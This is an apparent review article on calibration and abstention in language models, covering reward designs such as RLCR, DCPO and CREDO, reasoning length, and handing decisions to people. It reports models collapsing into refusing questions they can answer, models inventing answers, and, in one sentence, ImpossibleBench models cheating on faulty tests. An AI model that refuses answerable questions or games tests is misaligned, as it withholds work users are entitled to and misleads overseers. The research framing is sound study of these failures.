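GRPO can also change the threshold the model learns, because it divides by the group's standard deviation when it calculates an advantage. Suppose seven of eight responses are abstentions worth 0, and the eighth is a wrong answer worth −4.5. The group's average is −0.56 and its standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65. If the eighth response is instead a right answer worth 1, its advantage is +2.65. The two advantages are the same size because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the only reward that isn't zero.

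Once answers are rarer than about one per group, a wrong answer therefore discourages answering as much as a right one encourages it, whatever penalty the developer chose. The effective penalty is then 1, which makes the threshold 50% instead of the 82% intended at λ = 4.5. While answers are more common, the chosen penalty still has some influence.

For questions that the model would get right between 50% and 82% of the time, the two effects oppose each other. Training discourages answers when they are common and encourages them when they are rare, so the answer rate settles at roughly one per group. How often the model answers therefore depends on how many responses the developer samples per group, which is unrelated to how bad an error would be. The common refinement of discarding groups in which all rewards are equal doesn't prevent the collapse. It makes each update more effective but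 requires proportionally more sampling.

These results are consistent with TruthRL's success. TruthRL already uses a penalty of 1, so normalisation doesn't alter its threshold, and its training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. Jha and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Without the option to abstain, Granite answered 47% of the medical questions correctly, below the thresholds of 50% and 65% at which its abstention rose sharply. Qwen answered 67.5% correctly, above both thresholds, and kept answering most questions.

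Hard questions can easily meet the condition even for leading models. Che and colleagues report that at least 33 of more than 36 models in the original AA-Omniscience results scored below zero at a penalty of 1.

### Testing the collapse on real models

Che and colleagues tested their prediction on two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, using short factual questions. They mixed questions that the models usually got right with questions they usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points. The model had to start its response with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion couldn't cause a collapse.

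On 500 easy questions it had not seen in training, the smaller model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, and to at most 0.00002 by update 8,000. All three runs with different random seeds showed the same pattern. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of these questions right, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

A control experiment identified the reward signal from the hard questions as the cause. When Che and colleagues removed only that signal, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of the original run, the push from the reward and the pull from the KL penalty were both practically zero, as the theory predicts.

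The larger model was initially more cautious. Given the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It also collapsed into almost always abstaining within ten updates, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 more. The median probability then returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65. This was a single run. Jha and colleagues stopped after at most 500 updates, which is too early to see a recovery this late.

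The tests are good evidence that the mechanism exists in real language models, but not that it is common. Both models come from one family, and the researchers chose the questions to satisfy their first condition. They also haven't tested ordinary conversation, where a model can refuse at any point and in any words. Developers can easily watch for the problem by tracking how often the model answers questions it is known to get right, instead of relying on the average reward.

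### Rewarding a stated probability

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which trains a model to answer every question instead of abstaining, and then to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0.

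| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Confident errors cost much more than tentative ones. Stating 0% earns nothing either way, much like abstaining. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

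In the last form, the term (c − p)² is smallest when c equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so it should still give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 points, compared with 0.09 for an answer with a 30% chance.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier loss alone, an answer with a 40% chance of being right would lose an average of 0.24 points, even if the stated confidence were accurate. The model could avoid any loss by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for correctness removes this incentive, because the obviously wrong answer still earns 0 while the real attempt earns 0.16 on average.

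However, the incentive to improve is weak on very hard questions. Raising p from 5% to 10% adds less than 0.01 to p², and a model with no chance of answering correctly gains almost nothing from its first small improvement. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier loss. With double weight, the expected reward becomes p + p², which rises by at least as much as p does.

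The threshold is applied only when the model is in use, so the same model can work at both λ = 3 and λ = 9 without retraining. A model trained to abstain has one threshold built in, unless the penalty stated to it was also varied during training.

Che and colleagues compared the two designs in a simulation with λ = 4.5. At the strongest of three levels of information about question difficulty, the best possible system answered 47% of the questions and scored 0.199. A system trained to report its confidence answered 44% and scored 0.194, while one trained to abstain answered none of them.

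In real models, the researchers trained a confidence report on the same mixture of questions that had led the models to abstain. With the smaller model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.27 to 0.22. But if these figures cover the same questions, stating 69% every time would have scored 0.21. The larger model reached an accuracy of 94% and a Brier score of 0.05, against 0.06 for stating 94% every time. The confidence report therefore survived training, but there is little evidence that it separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity with a simple probe, so they didn't test whether it survives when the model has to state it in words.

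### Does training for calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues tested the confidence that Qwen3-8B stated after training. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) on five mathematics benchmarks was 0.139 with RLCR and 0.372 with GRPO. The AUROC was 0.753 with RLCR and 0.532 with GRPO, so RLCR also made the stated confidence much more useful for finding errors.

They argue that RLCR loses accuracy by doing this, because maximising accuracy conflicts with reducing calibration error. Their proof mainly assumes that the model is overconfident on the question and that its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Under these assumptions, making right answers more likely also raises average confidence, but reducing calibration error requires lowering it.

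The conflict disappears in a simple example. Suppose a model gives a right answer at 90% confidence half the time and a wrong answer at 70% confidence the other half. Its accuracy is 50% and its average confidence is 80%, a gap of 30 points. If it learns to give the right answer 60% of the time, its average confidence rises to 82%, but the gap shrinks to 22 points. Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones can't raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy, because each answer's confidence lies between 0 and 1. The proof doesn't account for this because it holds accuracy fixed when deriving how to improve calibration, even though its calibration objective depends on accuracy. RLCR's expected reward, 2pc − c², also rises with accuracy p at any stated confidence c above zero.

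A more convincing explanation for a loss of accuracy is that GRPO applies one advantage to the whole response, so the stated confidence also affects how training treats the reasoning. Suppose all eight responses to a question are right, seven of them at 90% confidence and one at 30%. RLCR's rewards are 0.99 for the seven and 0.51 for the other, so the hesitant response gets an advantage of −2.65. Training then discourages its reasoning, although only the stated confidence was poor.

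Ma and colleagues propose Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) to address this problem. It scores the reasoning and answer for correctness and the stated confidence for calibration, and applies each score only to the corresponding tokens. The target confidence is halfway between the response's own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if incorrect) and the accuracy of the whole group of responses.

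Before training, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.435. DCPO reduced it to 0.128, with an accuracy of 60.8%, about the same as GRPO's 60.4%. When the researchers stopped separating the two scores but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258. The separation seems to help, though the theorem doesn't explain why.

RLCR already provided most of the improvement in calibration, with an ECE only 0.011 higher than DCPO's. DCPO's advantage is mainly in accuracy, where RLCR reached 56.5%, and on some benchmarks in discrimination. How much accuracy RLCR loses relative to GRPO depends on the comparison. GRPO's accuracy fell to 57.4% when its prompt asked for a confidence, as RLCR's did. Under that prompt, RLCR did better than GRPO on three of the five benchmarks and worse only on the two AIME competitions, which have 30 problems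 each. But RLCR does seem to lose some accuracy, because GRPO was ahead by 1 to 5 percentage points on all three programming benchmarks, and by 2 to 7 points on all five mathematics benchmarks with a larger model, Qwen3-14B.

DCPO has its own flaw. It penalises the distance between the stated confidence and the target without squaring it, so the penalty isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose 60% of a group's answers are right and the model can't tell which. The target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. Stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24, but stating 80% gives 0.20, so the model does better by exaggerating. The proof that DCPO leads to accurate confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, which the method doesn't use.

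### Why models state the same few numbers

Two papers from September 2026 found that training with these rewards does not fix a more basic problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any confidence training. All three mostly stated a few high confidence values, and fewer than 5% of their responses stated a confidence below 50%. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. The trained model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

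This contradicts the clear gain in AUROC that Ma and colleagues found with the same reward and base model. Different training set-ups may explain the disagreement. Either way, a fall in ECE alone is weak evidence that RLCR has taught a model to recognise its errors.

The proposed explanation resembles the one for the collapse into silence. A model that states its confidence in words learns only from the numbers it samples, and the training update for each number is proportional to the probability of sampling it. If a model outputs "20%" once in a thousand responses, training can hardly teach it when 20% would be right. Che and colleagues' argument that confidence reports avoid the vanishing factor therefore applies to a number read directly from the model, and less clearly to one that the model writes. They acknowledge this but expect little harm in practice, because models tend to start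 out overconfident rather than stuck at zero.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' stated confidences cluster on a few values. It used an effective number of values, 1 ÷ Σ s², where s is the share of responses that state each value. If a model states 95% confidence in six of ten responses, 90% in three and 80% in one, the effective number is 1 ÷ (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about 2.2. The effective number was below ten for models trained with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO. Right and wrong answers often had exactly the same stated confidence, so no threshold could separate them.

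Their alternative, CREDO, doesn't ask the model to write a number. It reserves two special tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, and reads the probability that the model gives to each at a fixed place after the answer. The confidence is

c = P(high) ÷ [P(high) + P(low)]

The confidence c can take any value between 0 and 1, and the same text always gives the same result. It is also differentiable, so training can calculate directly how each internal setting affects c and adjust the settings to reduce the squared error. With a sampled number, training can only reward the numbers that happen to be drawn.

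Fan and colleagues also use the model's stated confidence to improve its answers. Within each group of responses, they give more weight in training to those whose outcome differs most from the stated confidence, such as confident errors and unexpected successes. They report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared, in both mathematics and programming.

CREDO reduces the problem of vanishing signals but doesn't remove it. Its training signal contains the factor c × (1 − c), where c is the model's confidence, so the signal is weak for a wrong answer at 99.9% confidence, where correction is most urgent. Users also can't get this confidence from the text alone, so the developer has to display it.

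*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* offers a remedy, CalibSFT, in which the model still writes its confidence as a number. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence in each with a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the outcome of that response. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that it learns to state low and middling confidence. For wrong responses, they train the model only on the confidence, not the reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

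### Asking only for "sure" or "unsure"

If models use only a few numbers to state their confidence anyway, a developer could ask for just two levels. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, had a model answer each question ten times and label each answer "sure" or "unsure". They grouped the answers by meaning and rewarded "sure" if at least five of the ten agreed with the labeled answer, and "unsure" if fewer did. A separate reward for correct answers discourages the model from repeating one wrong answer to collect the confidence reward. When the model is in use, "unsure" counts as an abstention.

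They trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on one set of factual questions and tested them on three others as well. Before training, Qwen answered every question on TriviaQA and got 51.7% right. After training, it got 51.3% right with its "unsure" answers excluded. With a common supervised method, which trains the model to abstain on questions it got wrong, it got only 15.1% right. On Natural Questions, which consists of searches people made on Google, the new method reduced accuracy more, with Llama's falling from 37.1% to 21.7%.

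Because the model still has to answer, it keeps practising on hard questions instead of learning to always refuse. Like semantic entropy, the reward for "sure" misses consistent errors. A model that repeats a common misconception in all ten answers is rewarded for sounding certain, and only the separate reward for accuracy discourages this.

### What holds across reward designs

With both kinds of reward, a model's starting habits limit what it can learn, because reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens what the model already does. Granite never learned to abstain on mathematics problems because it almost never abstained to begin with. When Liang and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, their model still learned to decline 65.1% of unanswerable questions. But it correctly explained what was missing in only 8.5% of cases, compared with 55.1% after the full procedure. Starting habits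 are also why a model's stated confidence stays close to the few values it used originally.

The best evidence for this comes from CalibSFT, because the researchers combined it with five confidence rewards, including RLCR and DCPO. Across 16 benchmarks, starting from the fine-tuned model improved calibration and discrimination for all five rewards, while accuracy stayed about the same. If one reward had caused the clustering, changing the starting point should not have helped the others.

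How the training examples are prepared also matters. Jha and colleagues expected that teaching Granite to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong would work better than replacing random answers with "I don't know". On the mathematics problems it worked worse: the model got 21% right, compared with 35% after random replacement. They suspect this was because "I don't know" was the answer in about 60% of the targeted examples but only 30% of the random ones. The model never went back to answering as readily as before.

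For questions that have an answer, the evidence favours training a model to report its confidence and applying a threshold later, over training it to abstain. Reporting confidence loses fewer right answers, avoids the known way for training to produce a model that refuses every question, and lets the developer change the threshold at any time. This conclusion is tentative because, of the researchers discussed here, only Che and colleagues compared the two designs directly, and their tests with real models used small models and short factual questions.

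When a question lacks information the model needs, explaining what is missing is more useful than giving a confidence score. If an owner asks for a dog's drug dose without giving its weight, a dose marked "5% confident" warns the owner that it may be wrong, but asking for the weight also shows them how to get a right answer. Rewards like those of Liang and colleagues are therefore still useful, and a developer could combine them with confidence reports for the questions the model tries to answer.

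## Whether more thinking time produces more caution

Developers can also give a model more time to think without changing its rewards or thresholds. More reasoning usually raises accuracy, at least up to a point, but there is much weaker evidence that it makes a model more likely to abstain. In one experiment on unanswerable questions, models abstained far more often after an intervention that shortened their reasoning by about a third to a half.

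### When to stop gathering evidence

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when someone who receives evidence piece by piece should stop and decide. His sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses. It divides the probability of each new piece of evidence under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. The test stops when the total reaches an upper or lower limit, which depends on how often one is willing to be wrong. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

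Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at first, and each signal independently points to the true one 70% of the time. Opposing signals cancel out, so only the lead of one hypothesis over the other matters. A system that stops at a lead of k signals is right with probability

0.7^k ÷ (0.7^k + 0.3^k)

For a lead of 2, the chance of a correct answer is 0.49 ÷ 0.58, or 84.5%. Each signal moves the lead towards the truth by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The final lead is 2 in the right direction in 84.5% of cases and 2 in the wrong direction in the rest, so it averages 1.379 in the right direction. The average wait is therefore 1.379 ÷ 0.4, or about 3.4 signals.

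| Lead at which the system stops | Right | Signals needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 |

Waiting for a lead of 4 instead of 2 adds 12.3 percentage points of accuracy and takes 5.9 more signals. The longer wait is worthwhile only if the harm from waiting for each signal is less than 0.123 ÷ 5.9, or about 0.021, of the value of being right. If delay does more harm than that, stopping at 2 is the better of the two policies, although it produces almost five times as many errors. A system that stops at 2 can still be perfectly calibrated if it reports 84.5% confidence rather than 96.7%, so more errors under time pressure are not by themselves evidence of overconfidence.

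Whether the system should give its answer is a separate decision. With an error penalty of λ = 9, the answering threshold is 90%, so the system should abstain if it has to stop at a lead of 2 but answer if it can wait for a lead of 3.

The example's assumptions that signals are independent and that questions are equally hard often fail for language models. If the second signal repeats the first, a lead of 2 is right only 70% of the time, but a system that counts the repetition as new evidence will be 84.5% confident. Suppose instead that the signals are independent, but are 70% reliable on half the questions and pure noise on the other half. A lead of 2 is then right 69% of the time if reached after two signals but only 63% of the time if reached after ten, because needing more signals to reach that lead suggests that they are noise. Long deliberation can therefore be associated with more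 errors without causing them.

A language model that thinks without tools receives no new evidence. It can work out what follows from the information it has, which helps a great deal in mathematics, but it cannot work out by reasoning a person's birthday that was missing from its training text.

### How developers add thinking time

A standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so getting it to do more before it answers usually means having it process more tokens. When a model writes out its reasoning, each step becomes input for the next, so the model can build on intermediate results that it couldn't have reached in one go. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget means raising the limit on this text or prompting the model to write more, but the model may still stop early.

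Forced continuation removes that choice. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced it in 2025 with s1, the predecessor of s1.1. When the model tries to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model has to write more. Goyal and colleagues had tried pause tokens in 2023. They trained a model to process a number of meaningless tokens before answering, which gives it extra computation but no written conclusions to build on.

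In a system that takes actions, developers can add a separate thinking step between actions. This lets the model reason about the result of a search or a program before it continues. Of these methods, this one is the closest to Wald's setting, because new evidence arrives between rounds of thinking. But none of these methods specifies what the model should do if it is still unsure at the end.

### Words of hesitation and changes of answer

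In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models change their answer when they appear to reconsider it, for example by writing "wait, let me check". They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models, on problems from five mathematics tests, and used a language model to mark every point where a solution reached a possible answer. People who checked a sample judged 94% of the marks correct.

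When a model continued reasoning from one possible answer to the next, the two answers were the same more than 90% of the time. In most models, this further reasoning corrected a wrong answer less than 2% of the time. All the reasoning after the first possible answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful second looks are, because most of them re-examine an answer that is already right. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and further reasoning raises that to 83%, it has corrected a net 15% of the errors. But the models re-examined their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, when they should do the reverse. A model that confirms its own answer five times also doesn't have five independent pieces of evidence, so if it grows more confident each time, it makes the mistake in the example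 above.

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured the probability R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave to "Wait" as the first word of a new paragraph. It averaged 15.4% in solutions that ended with a right answer and 25.8% in those that ended with a wrong one. They also found that the probability of the right answer tends to jump during a successful solution. "Wait" more often introduced an attempt to revise the reasoning before the jump, and typically introduced a check of a result already reached after it. These are correlations, and a hard problem could produce both more "waits" and more errors.

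Models can also learn to reason well without writing "wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on mathematics rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the 18 cases "wait" stayed nearly absent, and no similar phrase such as "hold on" replaced it. Some of the gains are inflated because at least one base model scored badly under the prompt it was given. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that started without the word picked it up when developers fine-tuned them on written-out reasoning. Models may therefore write "wait" mainly because their training examples contained it.

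Kou and colleagues tested what "wait" signals by inserting an arithmetic error into a correct partial solution and checking whether the model wrote the word or a similar expression within the next two sentences. In one model, OLMo-3, reinforcement learning made the use of "wait" more sensitive to errors, but it also made the model write the word more readily. Counting hesitant words is therefore a poor way to compare two models' caution, as one may simply use such words more freely.

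*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports a similar result for refusals on policy grounds. In its tests, reasoning mostly carried through a decision that was evident early on, and turning reasoning on did not improve the trade-off between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

### When longer reasoning helps and when it hurts

The benefit of thinking time is easiest to see when a model has less of it. In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) limited how many tokens Qwen3-4B could generate on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and made it answer when it reached the limit.

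| Token limit | Tokens used, on average | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 2,314 | 80.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,115 | 87.7% |
| 8,192 | 4,172 | 92.9% |
| 16,384 | 4,829 | 95.2% |

The returns diminish, as in Wald's example. The first increase in the limit adds 8.7 percentage points per 1,000 extra tokens, while the last adds 3.5. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration of stated confidence also improved as reasoning went on. But in AbstentionBench, larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy without making the model abstain more often when it should.

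Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy, an effect called inverse scaling. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find such cases. One task is to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but the question also includes up to five irrelevant statements about probability. To vary the length of the reasoning, the researchers sometimes asked the model to use a larger reasoning budget. Other times they left the length to the model, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by reasoning length.

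Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little reasoning and 85% to 90% right with long reasoning, whichever way the researchers varied the length. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but it did not fall this way when the researchers set the reasoning budget. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

Comparing five answers to the same question rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation, but confusion on one attempt could still make that answer both long and wrong. Setting the thinking budget is a better test of whether extra time does the harm, so the result for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence than the steeper fall for R1. This test is still imperfect because the prompts for large budgets used words such as "think harder" and "ultrathink", which suggest that a trivial question is difficult.

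The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what goes wrong. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but Claude Opus 4 and R1 recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its mathematics. When predicting students' grades with little reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, which was the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. In logic puzzles, doubt itself hindered the models, whose longest solutions kept second-guessing deductions and testing new possibilities.

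Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. They found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, and some models improved on some tasks with more reasoning. They measured accuracy on questions that all had an answer, so their results show that extra thinking can cause errors but not how confident the models were in those errors.

Training may be able to reverse the trend. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio models whose accuracy collapsed or fluctuated as their reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded the reasoning process as well as the answer, longer reasoning improved accuracy up to a point. Accuracy peaked at 77.1% with about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, or roughly two sentences.

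### Errors that become less consistent

A model can be wrong in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two in research for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They used a standard decomposition, in which bias is the consistent part of the error and variance is the part that changes between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

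incoherence = variance ÷ error

If the right answer is 10, a model that always outputs 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when total error falls. For example, if bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, total error drops from 10 to 4 while incoherence rises from 40% to 75%.

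Incoherence rose sharply when a model reasoned for longer than it usually did on the same problem, but fell slightly when the researchers raised the reasoning budget through the model's settings. The sharp rise therefore doesn't show that giving a model more time makes its errors less consistent. As with DeepSeek R1 on the counting questions, unusually long reasoning may be mostly a sign that the model is having trouble with the problem.

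Hägele and colleagues didn't measure confidence or abstention, but their result matters in practice for both. If errors after long reasoning mostly vary between attempts, semantic entropy should catch more of them, and unusual length could also be a warning. Combining several attempts reduced incoherence in the study, but the researchers point out that this may be impractical for systems that act, because some actions can't be undone.

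### Answering a question after recognising that it has no answer

If a model abstains too rarely, it may have failed to detect a reason to abstain or failed to act on one. More thinking time could help with the first failure but not necessarily the second. In August 2025, Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tried to distinguish these failures in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used competition problems that Shi and colleagues had altered, and told the models to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if a problem lacked information.

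The models abstained on 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems, but many of the failures were not confident errors. R1-Distill-Llama-8B invented an answer to 28% of the problems, while on another 55% it was still reasoning when it reached the token limit. In those unfinished attempts, it often hesitated at length over the same missing detail without abstaining.

Liu and colleagues looked for signs that the models had recognised that a question was unanswerable by interrupting their reasoning at many points and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had failed to finish, at least one interruption produced "I don't know". Since a model could say this by chance, they also asked it to explain why the question was unanswerable, and it often gave the right reason. But this request tells the model that the question is unanswerable, so a correct explanation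 is weak evidence that the model had already noticed.

The better evidence comes from a probe trained on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether a problem had an answer. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% for most of the models by the end. Thinking time therefore produced usable information about whether the question had an answer. But the probe shows only that this information is present, not that the model uses it, and the probe may also have picked up on traces of how the problems had been altered. The title's claim that the models "err knowingly" goes further than the evidence.

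The researchers then used the probe to intervene, checking it after each segment of reasoning. If it indicated that the question was probably unanswerable, they inserted an instruction that forbade assumptions and told the model to stop and say "I don't know" if anything was missing. They also cut the reasoning short. The table gives the results without and with the intervention on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems.

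| Model | Abstained, unanswerable | Right, answerable | Tokens, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% | 5,088 → 2,419 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% | 4,878 → 2,247 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% | 3,820 → 2,621 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% | 4,411 → 2,912 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% | 3,713 → 2,311 |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, and accuracy on answerable problems changed little. On UMWP, the set of simpler word problems, abstention rose by 7 to 30 points.

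Cutting the reasoning short without adding the instruction made the three tested models abstain more often, but also invent more answers. For Qwen3-8B, invented answers rose from 17% to 30%. With the instruction but no early stop, Qwen3-8B abstained on 74% of the unanswerable problems, almost as often as with both the instruction and the early stop. Stopping early forces the model to decide, and the instruction makes "I don't know" the expected answer if something is missing. ImpossibleBench similarly found that cheating fell sharply only when the prompt included instructions for handling a faulty test. The inserted instruction was also stricter than the original prompt, so its timing may not explain the whole gain. Like the training by Shi and colleagues, the method deals only with missing information.

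### Models that decide for themselves when to stop

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to let the model choose how long to think. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, they argue that reasoning models already have this ability but that the usual way of generating text hides it. In one of their examples, a model found the right answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

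One search method develops several partial solutions at once and repeatedly keeps those whose tokens have the highest average log probability. On 100 problems from MATH-500, a model with 7 billion parameters got 84% right with ordinary sampling, and its solutions averaged 3,419 tokens. With a search that kept four partial solutions, it got 92% right, and the average length was 2,609 tokens. When a solution chosen this way reached a point where it could end, the end marker was usually the most probable next token.

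The search finds shorter and better solutions, but it uses more computation overall, which the length doesn't show because it counts only the solution returned. "Knows when to stop" also overstates what the model does. The model assigns a high probability to ending a solution when it has assigned high probability to the text throughout, and it can assign just as high a probability to a familiar misconception. Huang and colleagues also use the solutions from the search in reinforcement learning to train the model to write shorter ones without a search, and report gains in both accuracy and efficiency.

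Brown and colleagues directly train a model to decide when to stop reasoning. They take a finished piece of reasoning and prompt the model for a short answer at up to 40 points within it. An answer counts as stable if it agrees with every later answer, including the final one. The model then learns to make its end-of-reasoning marker more likely where the answer is stable and less likely before that. A penalty keeps its other predictions close to those of the original model.

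On MATH-500, this training reduced Qwen3-4B's average output from 4,829 to 2,904 tokens, while accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. A fixed limit of 4,096 tokens saved less and lowered accuracy to 87.7%. Learned stopping works much better than a fixed limit because the model can stop early on easy problems and continue on hard ones. On five other tests, token use fell consistently, by 13% to 49%, but the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 3.8.

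This makes the model more efficient, but not more cautious. A wrong answer can also be stable, and the researchers deliberately train the model to stop in that case too, since further reasoning would only waste tokens. Wald's limits correspond to a probability of being right, whereas stability shows only that the model keeps giving the same answer.

Training raised the stopping signal's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.83 for identifying points at which the answer was right and would stay right, but this doesn't establish that the signal is a useful measure of confidence. A point can fail that test because the answer is settled and wrong or because it hasn't settled yet, and the AUROC doesn't separate the two. A system that abstains has to recognise the settled wrong answers in particular. The model had little opportunity to learn this in training, because labels based on the correct answers would have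 differed from the stability labels at only 689 of 40,000 points.

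## Pauses and handover to a person in systems that act

A chatbot that withholds an answer usually leaves the user no worse off than before, but stopping a car travelling at 45 miles per hour, or a program halfway through moving a company's files, has consequences of its own. Passing the decision to a person can help only if that person would decide better, can respond in time and is paying attention. Events on the roads of San Francisco and Tempe show what can happen when designers assume the last two conditions hold.

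### When doing nothing has a cost

The answering threshold derived earlier, λ ÷ (1 + λ), assumes that abstaining earns 0. If doing nothing costs d points instead, acting is better when p − λ(1 − p) is above −d, that is, when

p > (λ − d) ÷ (1 + λ)

At λ = 3, the threshold for acting falls from 75% to 50% if doing nothing loses 1 point, and to zero if it loses 3 points, as much as a wrong action. A system that loses a lot by pausing should therefore act on weaker evidence, and a designer who wants it to be more cautious first has to reduce that loss.

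Engineers give driverless cars a safe state to fall back on. Arizona's rules call this a minimal risk condition and give a complete stop as the example. But whether a stop is safe depends on where the car is and how many other cars stop at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for a reply in already congested streets. Torres (2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing. A commentary from Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis blocked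 others, so freeing one car could require moving another first.

A team of reviewers large enough for an average day may be far too small when one event makes every car uncertain at once, because the queue can grow very quickly. Suppose reviewers can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 6. If an outage raises that to 30, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after 15 minutes a new request has to wait 30 minutes.

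Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and it paused the service. It is now giving the cars information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which should reduce their requests for human checks. That is sensible if the cars were usually right, but Waymo gives no figure for how many of the checks prevented a mistake.

### Who should decide

A system should hand a case over when its own expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If an error does the same harm whoever makes it, the rule is

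machine's error rate × harm > person's error rate × harm + cost of asking

Suppose a hospital uses a system to read scans, and counts each error as 100 units of harm and each review by a doctor as 5. Handing a scan to a doctor is worthwhile when the doctor's error rate is more than 5 percentage points below the system's.

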